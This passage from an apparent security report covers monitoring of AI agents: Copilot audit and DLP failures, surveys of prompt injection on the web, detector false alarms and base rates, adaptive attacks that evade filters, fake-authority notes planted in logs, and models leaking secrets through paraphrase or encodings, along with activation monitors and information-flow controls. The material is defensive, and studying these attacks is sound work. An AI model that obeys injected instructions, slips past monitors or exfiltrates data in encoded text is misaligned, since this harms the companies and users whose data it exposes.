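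Microsoft fixed the logging by early October 2025. When Datadog tested again in November, two of the four entries no longer appeared consistently. The problem persisted when Datadog published its account in March 2026. By then, Microsoft's engineers had said they could not reproduce it. A single successful test after a fix is therefore weak evidence that a log will stay complete, so it makes sense to repeat such tests on a schedule.

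For the period with missing entries, Datadog recommends checking sign-ins to Copilot Studio, which Microsoft's login service records separately. An investigator can use these records to identify who could have changed an agent, but not what they changed.

### Labelled emails in Sent Items and Drafts

The second failure was in a control meant to keep Copilot away from confidential content. Companies can attach a sensitivity label such as "Confidential" to an email or document, and set a DLP policy that stops Copilot from processing anything with that label. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes a test of the policy working as intended, using a labelled email about an invented "Project Bunny". When asked about the project, Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the contents. Even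 a working policy may therefore reveal that a confidential email exists.

Customers began reporting on 21 January 2026 that Copilot Chat was summarising labelled emails despite such policies. Microsoft acknowledged the problem on 3 February in service advisory CW1226324, a notice to customers' administrators. It attributed the problem to a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders did not appear to be affected.

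Underhill (2026) reports in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls* that the repair began in early February. On 10 February Microsoft said the fix was still rolling out across its servers and that it expected to finish by its next update on 24 February. Office 365 for IT Pros called for a full report on the incident, partly because Microsoft had not said whether the error was old or came from a recent change. It also expressed surprise that Microsoft's testing had missed the error, because sent emails are an obvious place to look for confidential text.

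In ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, Microsoft said that the user had written the emails and that the fault gave nobody access to information "they weren’t already authorized to see". It said its access controls and data protection policies had "remained intact", but accepted that Copilot should have excluded the emails.

The point about access is fair, since none of the reports describes one employee reading another's mail. The claim about the policies is harder to accept. According to the advisory, as quoted by Windows Central, Copilot was summarising labelled messages even though "a DLP policy is configured". The settings may have remained intact, but Copilot did not follow them. A company adopts such a policy to keep the text away from the AI system, not to hide an employee's own emails from that employee.

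This fault matters for prompt injection because Aim Security suggested DLP tags as one of the defences after EchoLeak. During the weeks of CW1226324, a company that relied on labels to keep secrets out of the model's prompt had no such protection for two mail folders. The purchasing manager's folders, for example, might hold every price the manager had sent to colleagues. No report suggests that an attacker exploited the fault.

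An investigator would want to know which labelled emails Copilot had used, in whose conversations and since when. The DLP tool would probably have been little help, since it had blocked nothing. Copilot's audit records were more promising, because they have a field for the label of each item Copilot reads. A search for successful reads of items with a forbidden label might have produced a list. The same search would also make a good SIEM rule, because it should never match when the policy is working. However, the search depends on Microsoft having recorded these emails' labels correctly, and it is not clear from the published accounts whether it did.

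Customers noticed the fault on 21 January, but it could have begun earlier. Office Watch's *Microsoft Copilot Bug Read Confidential Emails Without Permission* reports that Microsoft had not said how many customers the fault affected.

Office 365 for IT Pros still recommends the policy, together with a setting that hides entire SharePoint sites from Copilot. Using both makes sense for documents, since one may work when the other fails, but the site setting does not cover mailboxes. Microsoft has since widened the label check, telling administrators that the policies would apply to Word, Excel and PowerPoint files wherever they are stored, including on an employee's own computer (Microsoft, 2026). Before that change, labels evidently did not protect files in every location.

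### What Copilot's audit records contain now

Splunk says Microsoft deliberately leaves the text of prompts and replies out of Copilot's audit records for privacy and security. Splunk compares these records to email audit records, which also leave out the message body. Microsoft (2026) calls this approach "metadata-first" in the post introducing its June 2026 playbook for investigators.

The metadata is fairly detailed. Microsoft documents fields that record what Copilot did with each item (such as reading or modifying it), whether the action succeeded, and which policy, if any, blocked it. Other fields identify the agent, its version, the language model and any plugins. One plugin value shows that Copilot searched the web. Besides the flag for injected text in a file or email, another flag marks prompts in which Microsoft's software detected an attempt to get around the model's rules.

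| What an investigator wants to know | Where to look | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Who used Copilot, when and in which program | Audit record | 180 days by default |
| Which files and emails Copilot read, and their labels | Audit record | 180 days by default |
| Whether a policy blocked an item | Audit record | 180 days by default |
| Whether Microsoft's software detected an attack | Audit record, as a yes or no | 180 days by default |
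| What the employee asked and what Copilot answered | Hidden folder in the employee's mailbox | Depends on the company's retention policy and any legal hold |

The 180-day figure comes from Microsoft's training page on Copilot auditing. Customers with Microsoft's more expensive licences automatically keep some audit records for a year, but only for email, SharePoint, OneDrive and the login service, not for Copilot. Seven months after an attack, a company with one of these licences may still see what an employee did in SharePoint, but not what Copilot read for that employee.

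A company can set a longer retention period for Copilot records, up to ten years with an additional licence, or copy them into a SIEM. It has to do so in advance, because a new retention policy does not extend how long records already in the log are kept. Under the default setting, the last records from before the August 2025 fix expired in February 2026, and those from the day customers first noticed the label fault expired in July 2026.

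Microsoft stores the text of Copilot conversations separately from the audit records, in a mailbox folder that neither users nor administrators can open directly. Investigators search it with eDiscovery, a tool meant mainly for legal cases. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Launches the Copilot Interaction Export API* (2025) describes a programming interface that returns the text of prompts for one named user at a time. Both tools are more useful for investigating a known suspect than for finding one. A SIEM rule that receives only the audit records cannot search for suspicious wording and can detect it only through Microsoft's two flags.

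The text of a conversation may also disappear before its metadata does. If a company deletes conversations after one day, Microsoft's process may take up to 16 days to remove them permanently. After that, an investigator would still have a record that Copilot read a certain email and answered a question, including the answer's identification number, but not the answer itself. A legal hold on the mailbox stops the deletion, so placing one is an urgent early step in an investigation.

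Companies have reasons to delete Copilot records early. Office 365 for IT Pros reports a warning from the law firm Redgrave that a list of files Copilot consulted could lead an opponent in a lawsuit to demand those files. Microsoft's *Separate Retention policies for Copilots and AI Apps* (2026) announced that administrators could set a shorter retention period for Copilot conversations than for Teams chats. Previously, one policy covered both. A legal department may welcome that option, but the security team needs to know before an incident how long the conversations are kept.

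## Searching for hidden instructions by pattern and by classifier

A SIEM rule for Copilot has to rely on Microsoft's two flags for suspected attacks, but a company that builds its own agents can inspect each document before a model reads it. The company can compare the text with known attack wording, as a signature does, or pass it to a classifier, a program trained on examples to distinguish hostile text from harmless text. Both methods stop some attacks, but the tests published in 2025 and 2026 suggest that neither works well as a source of alerts that an analyst has to investigate.

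### Three searches of the public web

Signatures are easy to test on the web because Common Crawl, a free archive, publishes a snapshot of two to three billion pages every month. *AI threats in the wild*, a 2026 Google blog post, describes a search of this archive. Google's researchers first looked for familiar phrases such as "if you are an AI". They then had Google's Gemini model judge whether each suspicious passage fit the subject of its page, and reviewed the results by hand. They needed the later steps because most of the phrase matches came from research papers, blog posts and security articles about prompt injection.

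The remaining cases were mostly pranks, attempts to make AI assistants recommend a business, and notices telling AI systems to stay away. One site sent AI readers to a page that never finishes loading. A few pages tried to steal data or delete the reader's files, but Google thought they were crude and unlikely to work. It saw little sign that attackers were using the data theft prompts researchers had published in 2025.

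Google repeated the search on several snapshots and found 32 per cent more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. It doesn't give the counts, so the rise could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari et al. (2026) searched about half of the October 2025 snapshot, or 1.2 billion web addresses. They collected known attack phrases and swapped in synonyms until they had 3,963 phrases, then used an algorithm that looks for all of them in a single pass through a page. This produced 27,860 matches, of which they accepted 12,075, on 9,676 pages, as real instructions to AI systems after review, so more than half of the matches were false alarms. Two search engines for internet-connected machines, Censys and Shodan, supplied another 3,312 instructions, for a total of 15,387.

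About half of the total (7,887) were in HTTP headers, the information a web server sends ahead of a page, which browsers do not display. The researchers accepted every match in a header without individual review because attack phrases have no ordinary reason to be there. In January 2026, they loaded the pages that had injections in the body and found only 236 injections visible to a reader. Another 1,583 had disappeared from their pages by then.

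Only 13 of the 15,387 texts were attempts to extract secrets. Site owners had placed about 80 per cent of the Common Crawl injections on their own sites, often to keep AI companies from copying their work. The most common template is a command for the model to ignore its instructions and return random numbers.

The researchers also tested whether the injections work. They picked 100 different injections and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received each page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. The researchers read every answer and found that the models had followed the injected text in 81 runs, or 1.6 per cent.

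How often models obeyed the injection depended heavily on the page's format. They obeyed in 3.9 per cent of runs with plain text, which removes the signs that a passage was hidden, and in 1.1 per cent with the page's HTML code. Small models given plain text obeyed in 8 per cent of runs. The rate was 0.2 per cent with the raw server response, partly because many of those responses were too long for the models to process. In six runs, a model warned about the injection and followed it anyway.

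These rates come from models that wrote summaries and had no tools, so they do not measure how often an agent would send an email or delete a file. They may also be slightly low, because an injection in a header could reach a model only in the raw format.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, used the company's telemetry for *Fooling AI Agents* (2026), which catalogues 22 ways of building an injection. One page, an advertisement for fake military glasses, contained 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it, and its author had labelled them by technique. Unit 42 knows of no such attack that succeeded against a working review system.

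Many of the 22 techniques would defeat a search for fixed phrases. An attacker can put invisible characters between the letters of a word or replace a Latin "a" with the identical-looking Cyrillic one. Some attackers split a sentence across several page elements, encode it, or repeat it in several languages. A script can also assemble the text a few seconds after the page loads, by which time a scanner may already have finished.

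### Why a count of known patterns is a minimum

| Search | Where it looked | What it could find | What it had to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Several Common Crawl snapshots | Familiar wording that Gemini and a reviewer also judged suspicious | New wording, most social media, and anything Gemini wrongly dismissed |
| Khodayari and colleagues | Half of one snapshot, plus Censys and Shodan | Any of 3,963 phrases, including in headers and comments | Other phrasings, most other languages, text in images, pages behind a login |
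| Unit 42 | Its own company's telemetry | Disguised and encoded text as well as plain text | Pages its products never inspected, and tricks its detectors did not recognise |

All three would also miss a site that shows the injection only to AI agents and a harmless page to everyone else. None covered private email, which carried the instructions in EchoLeak.

Khodayari and colleagues therefore call their result a lower bound, since a search for known phrases misses any phrase not on the list. The count covers instructions aimed at AI systems, and not all of those are attacks. Reading "15,000 injections" as 15,000 attempted crimes would overestimate the danger on the pages searched, and the count leaves out pages and emails the search could not reach.

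The search method also affects what the injections appear to look like. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates account for 95 per cent of their cases, and they suggest that blocking those templates could help defenders a lot. That is sensible, but a search that starts from a list of phrases will find texts that resemble each other. Unit 42 reports that 37.8 per cent of the injections in its telemetry were in visible plain text, while Khodayari and colleagues could confirm this for fewer than 2 per cent of theirs. The two teams collected different pages and counted differently, so neither share describes the web as a whole.

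In a controlled test reported in *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) ran a small set of keyword rules on a mix of attacks and ordinary requests. The rules raised no false alarms on the ordinary requests but caught only 3.5 per cent of the attacks. The same rules also flagged 23 per cent of a separate set of harmless texts about security. A longer list of keywords would catch more attacks, but it would also match more of the articles, training material and incident reports that quote them.

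Unit 42's article, for example, opens with a "directive for AI agents" to treat the page as educational and not to follow the commands quoted in it. The directive is meant to protect readers, but it also gives AI systems instructions from within a web page, so a signature could easily flag it.

### How classifiers learn, and what confuses them

A classifier can detect an injection without matching an exact phrase. Its developers train it on thousands of texts that people have labelled as injections or harmless, and it learns which combinations of words tend to go with each label. It gives each new text a score between 0 and 1, and the software raises an alert if the score is above a threshold, often 0.5. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text.

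Shire and Kim trained three classifiers and tested them on texts from the same collections as the training examples. The best one caught nearly all the attacks and flagged only about 1 per cent of the harmless texts. They then gave it real questions and requests from public chat collections, chosen because they dealt with security, instructions or AI, and it flagged 31 per cent of them. One of the simpler classifiers gave a high score to a request for help writing instructions that would resist attacks.

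Training the classifier on 419 additional harmless examples written in security language helped only in part. The false-positive rate fell from 48 per cent to 0.1 per cent on other texts written in the same way, but it stayed at 31 per cent on the requests from public collections. Moving the threshold did not solve the problem either, because the classifier scored many of these harmless requests above 0.9. These false positives would affect a security team more than most departments, because its email is full of security language.

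Ready-made classifiers have similar problems. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) compares two on text unlike their training data. Protect AI's detector wrongly flagged 4.2 per cent of harmless texts but caught only 8 per cent of indirect injections. Deepset's caught 99.8 per cent of attacks but also flagged 82.4 per cent of harmless texts. The paper also tests a general language model as the judge, varying only the wording of its instructions. Depending on the wording, the model caught from 11 to 93 per cent of indirect injections, with false-positive rates of 1.4 and 18.9 per cent respectively.

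Recent models are better judges but still make many mistakes. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used injections from pages that a browser agent had visited between September 2025 and September 2026. They rewrote the surrounding pages to protect privacy and made two versions of each, identical except for the injection, so a detector can't score well by noticing that hostile pages tend to come from a certain kind of site.

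| Detector | Harmless pages wrongly flagged, by page format |
|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 1.4 to 7.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.8 to 4.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 13.8 to 15.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.1 to 21.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.9 to 71.1% |

Chen and colleagues, several of whom work at the AI search company Perplexity, trained BrowseSafe-Guard, a small classifier, on other pages from the same collection, which gives it an advantage over the general models. The harmless pages may also be harder to classify than average, because most are copies of pages that had contained an injection or that a detector had flagged. Even so, the strongest available models wrongly flag several per cent of harmless pages, so analysts would probably struggle to review every flagged page.

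Chen and colleagues also found that some models detect an injection when prompted to look for one but follow the same injection while performing a task. This supports checking text in a separate step, even when the same model does the checking and runs the agent.

### Ten hostile documents in a million

Suppose a company's agents read 1,000,000 documents a day, 10 of which are hostile. Suppose also that a detector catches 99 per cent of hostile documents and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. Each day it would raise about 10 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones. An analyst who opened an alert at random would have roughly one chance in a thousand of finding an attack.

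In general, if *p* is the share of documents that are hostile, *t* the share of those that the detector catches and *f* its false-positive rate, the share of alerts that are true is

*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When *p* is tiny, the false-positive rate matters far more than the catch rate. Catching every attack would add one true alert every ten days. Reducing the false-positive rate to 0.01 per cent would leave about 100 false alerts a day, and roughly one alert in eleven would be real.

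| False-positive rate | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are true | Work at five minutes an alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% | 834 hours |
| 0.1% | 10 | 1,000 | 1% | 84 hours |
| 0.01% | 10 | 100 | 9% | 9 hours |
| 0.001% | 10 | 10 | 50% | Under 2 hours |

People tend to judge a detector by the share of attacks it catches and overlook how rare attacks are, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. In 1999, the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson considered intrusion detection on a system with a million log records a day, about twenty of them from attacks. He concluded that a useful detector could raise no more than about one false alarm per 100,000 records.

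An injection rate of ten in a million is a reasonable guess for the open web. Khodayari and colleagues found injections on about 8 pages per million, although most were not hostile and their search missed others. Nobody has published a comparable figure for company email. Shire and Kim did the same calculation with a far higher attack rate, one injection among 999 harmless texts, and found that only 7 per cent of their best classifier's alerts would be for real injections.

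Perplexity's classifier and a set of 25 text patterns flagged about 1.09 million different pages as suspicious in a little over a year. Chen and colleagues had three large models vote twice on each page and kept the 5.3 per cent that received at least four of the six votes. By the company's own later standard, then, roughly 19 in 20 suspicious pages were false alarms. This figure doesn't measure the classifier's own accuracy, because the sample included many pages that only the patterns had matched, and models rather than people decided which injections were real.

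It is also hard to show that a detector's false-positive rate is as low as 0.01 per cent. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) mentions a classifier with a reported rate of 0.5 per cent on a test set of 465 texts, taken from the same source as its training data. One false alarm in a set that small amounts to a rate of at least 0.2 per cent. Even with no false alarms, a tester would need about 30,000 harmless texts to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below 0.01 per cent, and those texts would have to resemble the company's own.

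Setting the detection threshold is another difficulty. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) compares detectors by how many attacks they catch at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. It sets the threshold using the same harmless texts on which it measures that rate. The paper notes that this favours the detectors, because a company has to choose the threshold before it sees the documents it will need to check.

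False positives do less damage if nobody has to investigate each alert. Software can withhold a flagged document from the agent and tell the user, who can still open it. At a 1 per cent false-positive rate, an agent that reads one email for a task would rarely be interrupted. However, an agent that reads 100 documents for a report would lose at least one harmless document in 63 per cent of its tasks, if the errors are independent. People who see the warning that often will probably learn to click past it.

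A company can also start with a detector that needs little computing power and run a more thorough one on whatever it flags, as both Google and Chen and colleagues did. The two are likely to make related mistakes. All three of Shire and Kim's classifiers struggled with harmless security language, so a second classifier might repeat many of the first one's errors. If each detector wrongly flagged 1 per cent of harmless documents, both would wrongly flag only 0.01 per cent if their mistakes were unrelated, but the real figure is likely to be higher. Different evidence, such as what the agent did after reading the document, would be more independent, though detectors that use it have a base-rate problem too. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports 12 false alerts for every true one from one such detector when 2 per cent of the agents' runs were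 under attack.

### Attackers who test against the filter

All of these catch rates come from attacks that weren't written to evade the detector being tested. An attacker who knows about a filter can word the text to evade it, which is how EchoLeak got past Microsoft's classifier, or keep rewriting the text until it passes.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). Some of the defences were against prompt injection and others against users who try to get forbidden answers. For each defence, a program or a person proposed an attack, scored the result and used the score to improve the next attempt. Original evaluations of most of the defences had found attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the twelve.

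Four of the twelve defences were injection detectors. Automated attacks beat three of them, including Google's commercial Model Armor, in over 90 per cent of cases, and the fourth, PIGuard, in 71 per cent. More than 500 people also took part in an online attack competition. Together they broke every scenario on a selection of the defences, while the automated search broke 69 per cent.

Many of the successful texts were mundane. One presented a harmful action as a routine record-keeping step under a new company policy. A detector strict enough to flag that text would also flag real company policies, so attackers who adapt this way raise the false-positive rate as well as lowering the catch rate. The example also fits Ye and colleagues' finding that injected text works best when the model takes it for a legitimate request.

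The attackers in this study had plenty of computing power, and their automated search had access to each detector's confidence score. A criminal might lack these advantages. Someone who emails a company usually gets no feedback from its filter. But an attacker can practise on detectors that anyone can download, such as Protect AI's, or buy the same office product as the victim and practise on that.

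Newer work supports this. Chen and colleagues took injections from real websites and had a program revise them after each failure, using a record of what the agent had done. The original injections succeeded in a few per cent of tasks, while the revised ones succeeded in 79 per cent on average and in 95 per cent against the most vulnerable agent. These attacks targeted the agents themselves rather than separate filters.

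People usually defend filters by saying that they make attacks harder. Nasr and colleagues partly agree, calling detectors "a useful—but limited—component of a broader defense strategy" because they are easy to install and block some unsophisticated attacks. The web searches support this. Most of the injections they found were copies of a few crude templates, and someone who pastes a template into a thousand websites will not rewrite it for each company's filter.

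The argument is much weaker for a thief who wants one company's price list. That attacker needs only one version of the instructions that works, and can use software to do the rewriting. Google expects automation to lower the cost of such attacks further. A filter is still worth having if it is cheap and interrupts little work, but a company shouldn't give an agent access to sensitive files on the assumption that the filter will block such an attack.

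### Instructions hidden in the logs

Many security teams now use a language model to sort thousands of alerts, summarise incidents and suggest responses. But attackers write some of the text the model reads. A web server's log records the address a visitor requested, the name their browser reported and any username they tried. An attacker can put instructions for the model in any of these fields without breaking into anything, because the server also records failed requests.

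In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) tested this with GPT-4o mini, a small, older OpenAI model. They generated artificial log entries for attacks such as password guessing and SQL injection, and added a note to each. The model's task was to label the entry as malicious or harmless, summarise it, or recommend a response. Each combination of task, attack and defence included 120 malicious entries.

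Plain commands to ignore previous instructions never got a malicious entry labelled harmless. Notes written as if from the security team, stating that the entry was already approved, worked much better. So did notes that imitated the formatting around the log, so that the entry seemed to end and an official verdict seemed to follow.

| Job | Kind of note | Success with no defence | Success with defences |
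|---|---|---|---|
| Label the entry | False authority | 68% | 33% |
| Label the entry | False formatting | 17% | 16% |
| Summarise it | False authority | 49% | 24% |
| Summarise it | False formatting | 96% | 38% |
| Recommend a response | False authority | 34% | 20% |
| Recommend a response | False formatting | 39% | 10% |

The defences in the table are tags around each log field, a warning that the fields are untrusted, and a fixed set of permitted answers. Adding more protection did not always help. False-authority attacks succeeded in 15 per cent of the labelling tests with only the tags and the warning, and more than twice as often when the fixed set of answers was added.

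Summaries are the most worrying case because the failure is hard to see. The model left the attack out, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act, but rarely called it harmless explicitly. An analyst who reads a summary describing routine traffic has no reason to open the original entry, and a rule that checks for wrong labels would not detect the failure.

Real logs are messier than these, and current models may resist such notes better, so the percentages are a poor guide to any particular product. Pandey and Bhujang found that such results go out of date quickly. Their simulated analyst, built from earlier published findings, predicted that plain commands would succeed 92 per cent of the time when the model had no defences, but the real model ignored them.

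They recommend that the assistant cite the specific log fields behind any harmless verdict, and that a person review its advice on serious alerts. Older tools also help. A signature for SQL injection still matches the hostile request regardless of the note beside it, so a company can forbid the assistant to close any alert that a conventional rule raised.

That protection is missing when no conventional rule has fired, as in the example of the supplier's email. In that case, an investigator might ask an AI assistant to read the email, the prompt and the reply, and to explain why the agent sent the prices. The assistant would be reading the same instructions that misled the agent, possibly with access to more of the company's files.

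## Leaking data in reworded or encoded text

Since input filters miss some hostile instructions, companies also use data loss prevention (DLP) software to inspect outgoing data. It works best when the data leaves in the form the company stores it in. But an attacker can instruct a language model to summarise, translate or encode the same information in seconds.

### How DLP software recognises confidential content

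The simplest method is to match a pattern. Microsoft's *Learn about sensitive information types* describes a pattern as a main element with optional supporting evidence. The main element is often a regular expression, which specifies the format of the text, such as eight digits with periods in certain places. Some patterns add a checksum, a calculation that genuine numbers satisfy. For example, the last digit of a payment card number depends on the others, so a random number of the right length has a one in ten chance of passing. Supporting evidence is usually a keyword near the number.

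Microsoft's *What the sensitive information types in SharePoint Server 2016 look for* includes a rule for American bank routing numbers. The rule requires nine digits that don't start with 4, 5 or 9, and a related keyword within 300 characters. It has no checksum, so without the keyword requirement it would match many part numbers and order numbers.

Exact data matching compares outgoing text with real values from a company database, such as customer account numbers. This produces fewer false alarms, because a random nine-digit number is unlikely to be in the database.

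Document fingerprinting recognises whole documents. In Microsoft's version, an administrator uploads a blank form, such as a patent template, and the software stores a hash, a code computed from the form's wording. The software can then recognise completed copies. The administrator sets how much of the text must match, from 30 to 90 per cent, or requires an exact match, which fails if the text changes at all. Cisco, which also makes DLP software, sells a similar tool that finds complete or partial copies of documents a company has indexed.

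DLP software can also read the sensitivity label on a file without examining the text. Finally, a company can train a classifier to recognise a type of document, such as contracts, from examples.

### One sentence in four versions

Suppose a confidential memo says, "We will buy Halden Foods on Friday and pay the £4.2 million from account 204871936." An agent that has read the memo could leak this to an outsider in at least four ways. It could copy the sentence, summarise it as "the Halden deal closes this week for just over four million", translate it into French, or spell out the account number as "two zero four eight seven one nine three six".

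The table shows which methods would still match if the agent put the sentence in a new email. The answers are inferred from how each method works.

| Method | Copied | Summarised | Translated | Number in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern: nine digits near "account" | Yes | No | Only if "compte" is also a keyword | No |
| Exact match with a list of the company's accounts | Yes | No | Yes | No |
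| Fingerprint of the memo | Unlikely, as one sentence is too small a part | No | No | Unlikely |
| Label on the memo | Only if the email inherits it | Only if the email inherits it | Only if the email inherits it | Only if the email inherits it |
| Trained classifier | Perhaps | Perhaps | Perhaps, if it learned from French texts | Perhaps |

The company could add a pattern for digits written as words, but the attacker could then ask for Roman numerals or a simple cipher. The summary is harder to detect because it contains no number to match, and the news of the purchase may be worth more than the account number.

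A DLP tool could instead try to recognise the meaning of the text. Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, gives the example of "Avoid procrastination" and "Stop postponing what you seek to do", which mean the same but have no words in common. Wahle trained language models on different types of paraphrase and used them to detect plagiarism. The models were 89.6 per cent accurate on Wikipedia passages but only 66.5 per cent accurate on passages from scientific papers. People were less accurate, at 78.4 and 55.7 per cent. These results concern plagiarism, not leaks, but they suggest that a DLP tool that matched meanings would make many mistakes.

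DLP is still useful when employees send the wrong attachment or attackers don't disguise the data. Labels are the only method in the table that doesn't depend on wording, but they don't help unless the software carries them over to whatever the model writes.

### Reading the model's activity instead of its output

Encoding a password takes some computation inside the model, even if the result looks like ordinary prose. *MIRAGE* (Revankar, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a monitor could detect that computation in eight small open models, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, using nine families of encoding. Some were mechanical, such as letter substitution, and others hid the secret in fluent text, such as an acrostic.

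Their method resembles the one Ye and colleagues used to study role labels. The researchers recorded each model's internal activations as it wrote each token, then trained a simple classifier on them to distinguish encoding from ordinary writing. They trained it on eight of the nine families and tested it on the ninth, leaving out each family in turn. The classifier recognised the unfamiliar encodings almost perfectly in most of the models, which suggests that different encodings produce similar activations.

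For a more realistic test, the researchers gave one of the models, Qwen-7B, five tools and some secret credentials. They then ran 126 scenarios, of which 81 were attempts to make the agent leak the credentials and 45 were harmless tasks. The monitor's first signal was the strongest sign of encoding in any run of five tokens. This missed attacks in which the agent had a tool do the encoding, so the monitor also scored the model's activity just before it began to answer. The researchers hadn't predicted that low scores at that point would indicate an attack, but attacks averaged 0.11 and harmless tasks 0.62.

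The combined monitor reached an AUC of 0.918. AUC stands for "area under the curve", and the curve plots the share of attacks a monitor catches against its false-positive rate as the alert threshold changes. AUC is also the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless case, with ties counting as half:

AUC = P(*a* > *h*) + ½ P(*a* = *h*),

where *a* is the attack's score and *h* the harmless case's. A monitor that scored cases at random would put the attack first half the time, so 0.5 is chance, while a perfect monitor scores 1. There are 3,645 ways to pair one of the 81 attacks with one of the 45 harmless tasks, and an AUC of 0.918 means that the monitor ranked about 3,350 of those pairs correctly.

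A company can't tell from the AUC how many alerts to expect, because that depends on the threshold. When Revankar and colleagues allowed false alarms on 5 per cent of the harmless tasks, the monitor caught 76 per cent of the attacks. That rate of false alarms is far too high if an analyst has to investigate every alert.

The catch rate also includes attacks that did no harm. Qwen-7B refused 27 of the 81 attacks before encoding anything. At the thresholds the researchers chose for deployment, the monitor caught 50 of the other 54.

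### How much better is it than reading the text?

Revankar and colleagues contrast their result with an AUC of 0.518, barely better than chance, for a monitor that reads only the output. The comparison is indirect because the output monitor's score comes from a separate test with 1,266 attempted attacks and 1,050 harmless answers. That monitor measured perplexity, which is how surprising a text is to a language model. On the same test, the internal monitor scored 0.969. Another measure of the output alone, the share of digits in each answer, scored 0.874, probably because several of the encodings turn letters into numbers.

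Other text detectors also did much better than 0.518 on average. The next table gives their results on encodings absent from their training data, where Qwen-7B did the encoding.

| Detector | Average AUC | AUC on its worst encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Word statistics | 0.818 | 0.552 |
| DeBERTa, a small language model trained for the task | 0.846 | 0.295 |
| Qwen-7B reading the finished text | 0.890 | 0.084 |
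| Monitor of Qwen-7B's internal activity | 0.997 | 0.983 |

An AUC far below 0.5 means the detector usually gave harmless texts the higher scores. An attacker can choose the encoding, so the right-hand column matters more than the average. The internal monitor has a large advantage in that column, at least for Qwen-7B. It did worse with Mistral-7B, where its AUC fell to 0.762 on secrets hidden in the wording of a story.

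### False alarms and access to the model

People encode text for ordinary reasons, such as preparing an email attachment or teaching a class about ciphers. Revankar and colleagues tried 46 ordinary encoding requests on three models. The monitor raised no false alarms with Qwen-7B, but it flagged 18.8 per cent of the requests with Mistral-7B and every one with Phi-3.5. They attribute the difference to the models. In Phi-3.5, the monitor can't distinguish the activity produced by explaining an encoding from the activity produced by using it to hide a credential.

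With Mistral-7B, adding 200 harmless explanations of encodings to the data used to set the threshold brought the false alarm rate below 5 per cent. With Qwen-7B, the monitor raised no false alarms in 46 requests, but the true rate could still be about 6 per cent, and in a smaller test the monitor did flag harmless acrostics and explanations.

Attackers might also learn to avoid the monitor. Revankar and colleagues tried 120 injections using 24 strategies, and none produced a correctly encoded credential without setting off the monitor at its normal threshold. However, only six of the 120 produced a correctly encoded credential at all, so this is weak evidence. In another test, software found text that suppressed the signal, but the encoding then failed. The researchers call this a pattern in their tests, not proof that evasion is impossible.

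The main practical obstacle is that the monitor needs access to the model's internal activations, and a company that uses a hosted model usually receives only text. The provider could run such a monitor and report a yes or no result, much as Microsoft does with its flags for suspected injections. A company that runs an open model on its own servers could run the monitor itself, but should first test whether it works on that model, since it would be useless on one like Phi-3.5.

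Even a perfect detector of encoded text would not detect whether a message discloses confidential information. In the supplier email example, the agent writes the competitors' prices in plain English, so there may be no encoding to detect.

An attacker can also train a model to leak data. Wahle's thesis includes a study of models that hide private information in fluent text, and *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) shows that a tampered model can send out users' details through normal-looking tool calls. Because the attacker supplies the model, the company might find no hostile email or web page to investigate. Revankar and colleagues did not test models trained to suppress the signal their monitor uses.

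### Controlling where data can go

The alternative to inspecting data is to restrict where it can go. An egress allow-list specifies which addresses an agent may contact or which people it may write to. Encoding the data doesn't help the attacker, because the software checks only the destination. Zhang and Pei say strict lists of permitted connections also reduce exposure to their attack.

Such lists have gaps, which EchoLeak exploited by sending data through a trusted Microsoft Teams address. They also don't restrict what the agent sends to an approved address. The supplier would be on any sensible list of email contacts, so the agent could send it competitors' prices as easily as a reply about delivery dates.

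Information-flow control, studied since the 1970s, tracks where data came from as well as where it is going. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI agents in a Microsoft system called FIDES. Every piece of data has a confidentiality label, which lists who may read it, and an integrity label, which records whether it came from a trusted source. When a model reads several pieces of data, only people allowed to read all of them may read its output, and one untrusted piece makes the whole output untrusted.

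Before each tool call, ordinary software checks the labels against rules. Under the confidentiality rule, the agent may send data only if every recipient is allowed to read it.

In the price-list example, suppose the purchasing team may read the list, and the manager and the supplier may read the supplier's email. Only the manager is in both groups, so only the manager may read a reply based on both documents. The software would stop the agent from sending the reply to the supplier, even if the agent had translated the prices or put them into a cipher, because the label doesn't depend on the wording.

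The same rule would also block a harmless answer about delivery dates if the agent had read the price list earlier in the task. A separate rule, which allows important actions only when the request is trusted, causes a similar problem because once an agent reads an outsider's email, everything it does next counts as untrusted.

FIDES reduces this problem by hiding untrusted text from the main model, which plans the task. The software stores an email as a variable and gives the main model only the variable's name. The main model can pass the variable to a tool or have a second, quarantined model summarise it. The quarantined model reads the email but has no tools, so injected instructions can't make it send anything. Willison proposed this division of work under the name "dual LLM".

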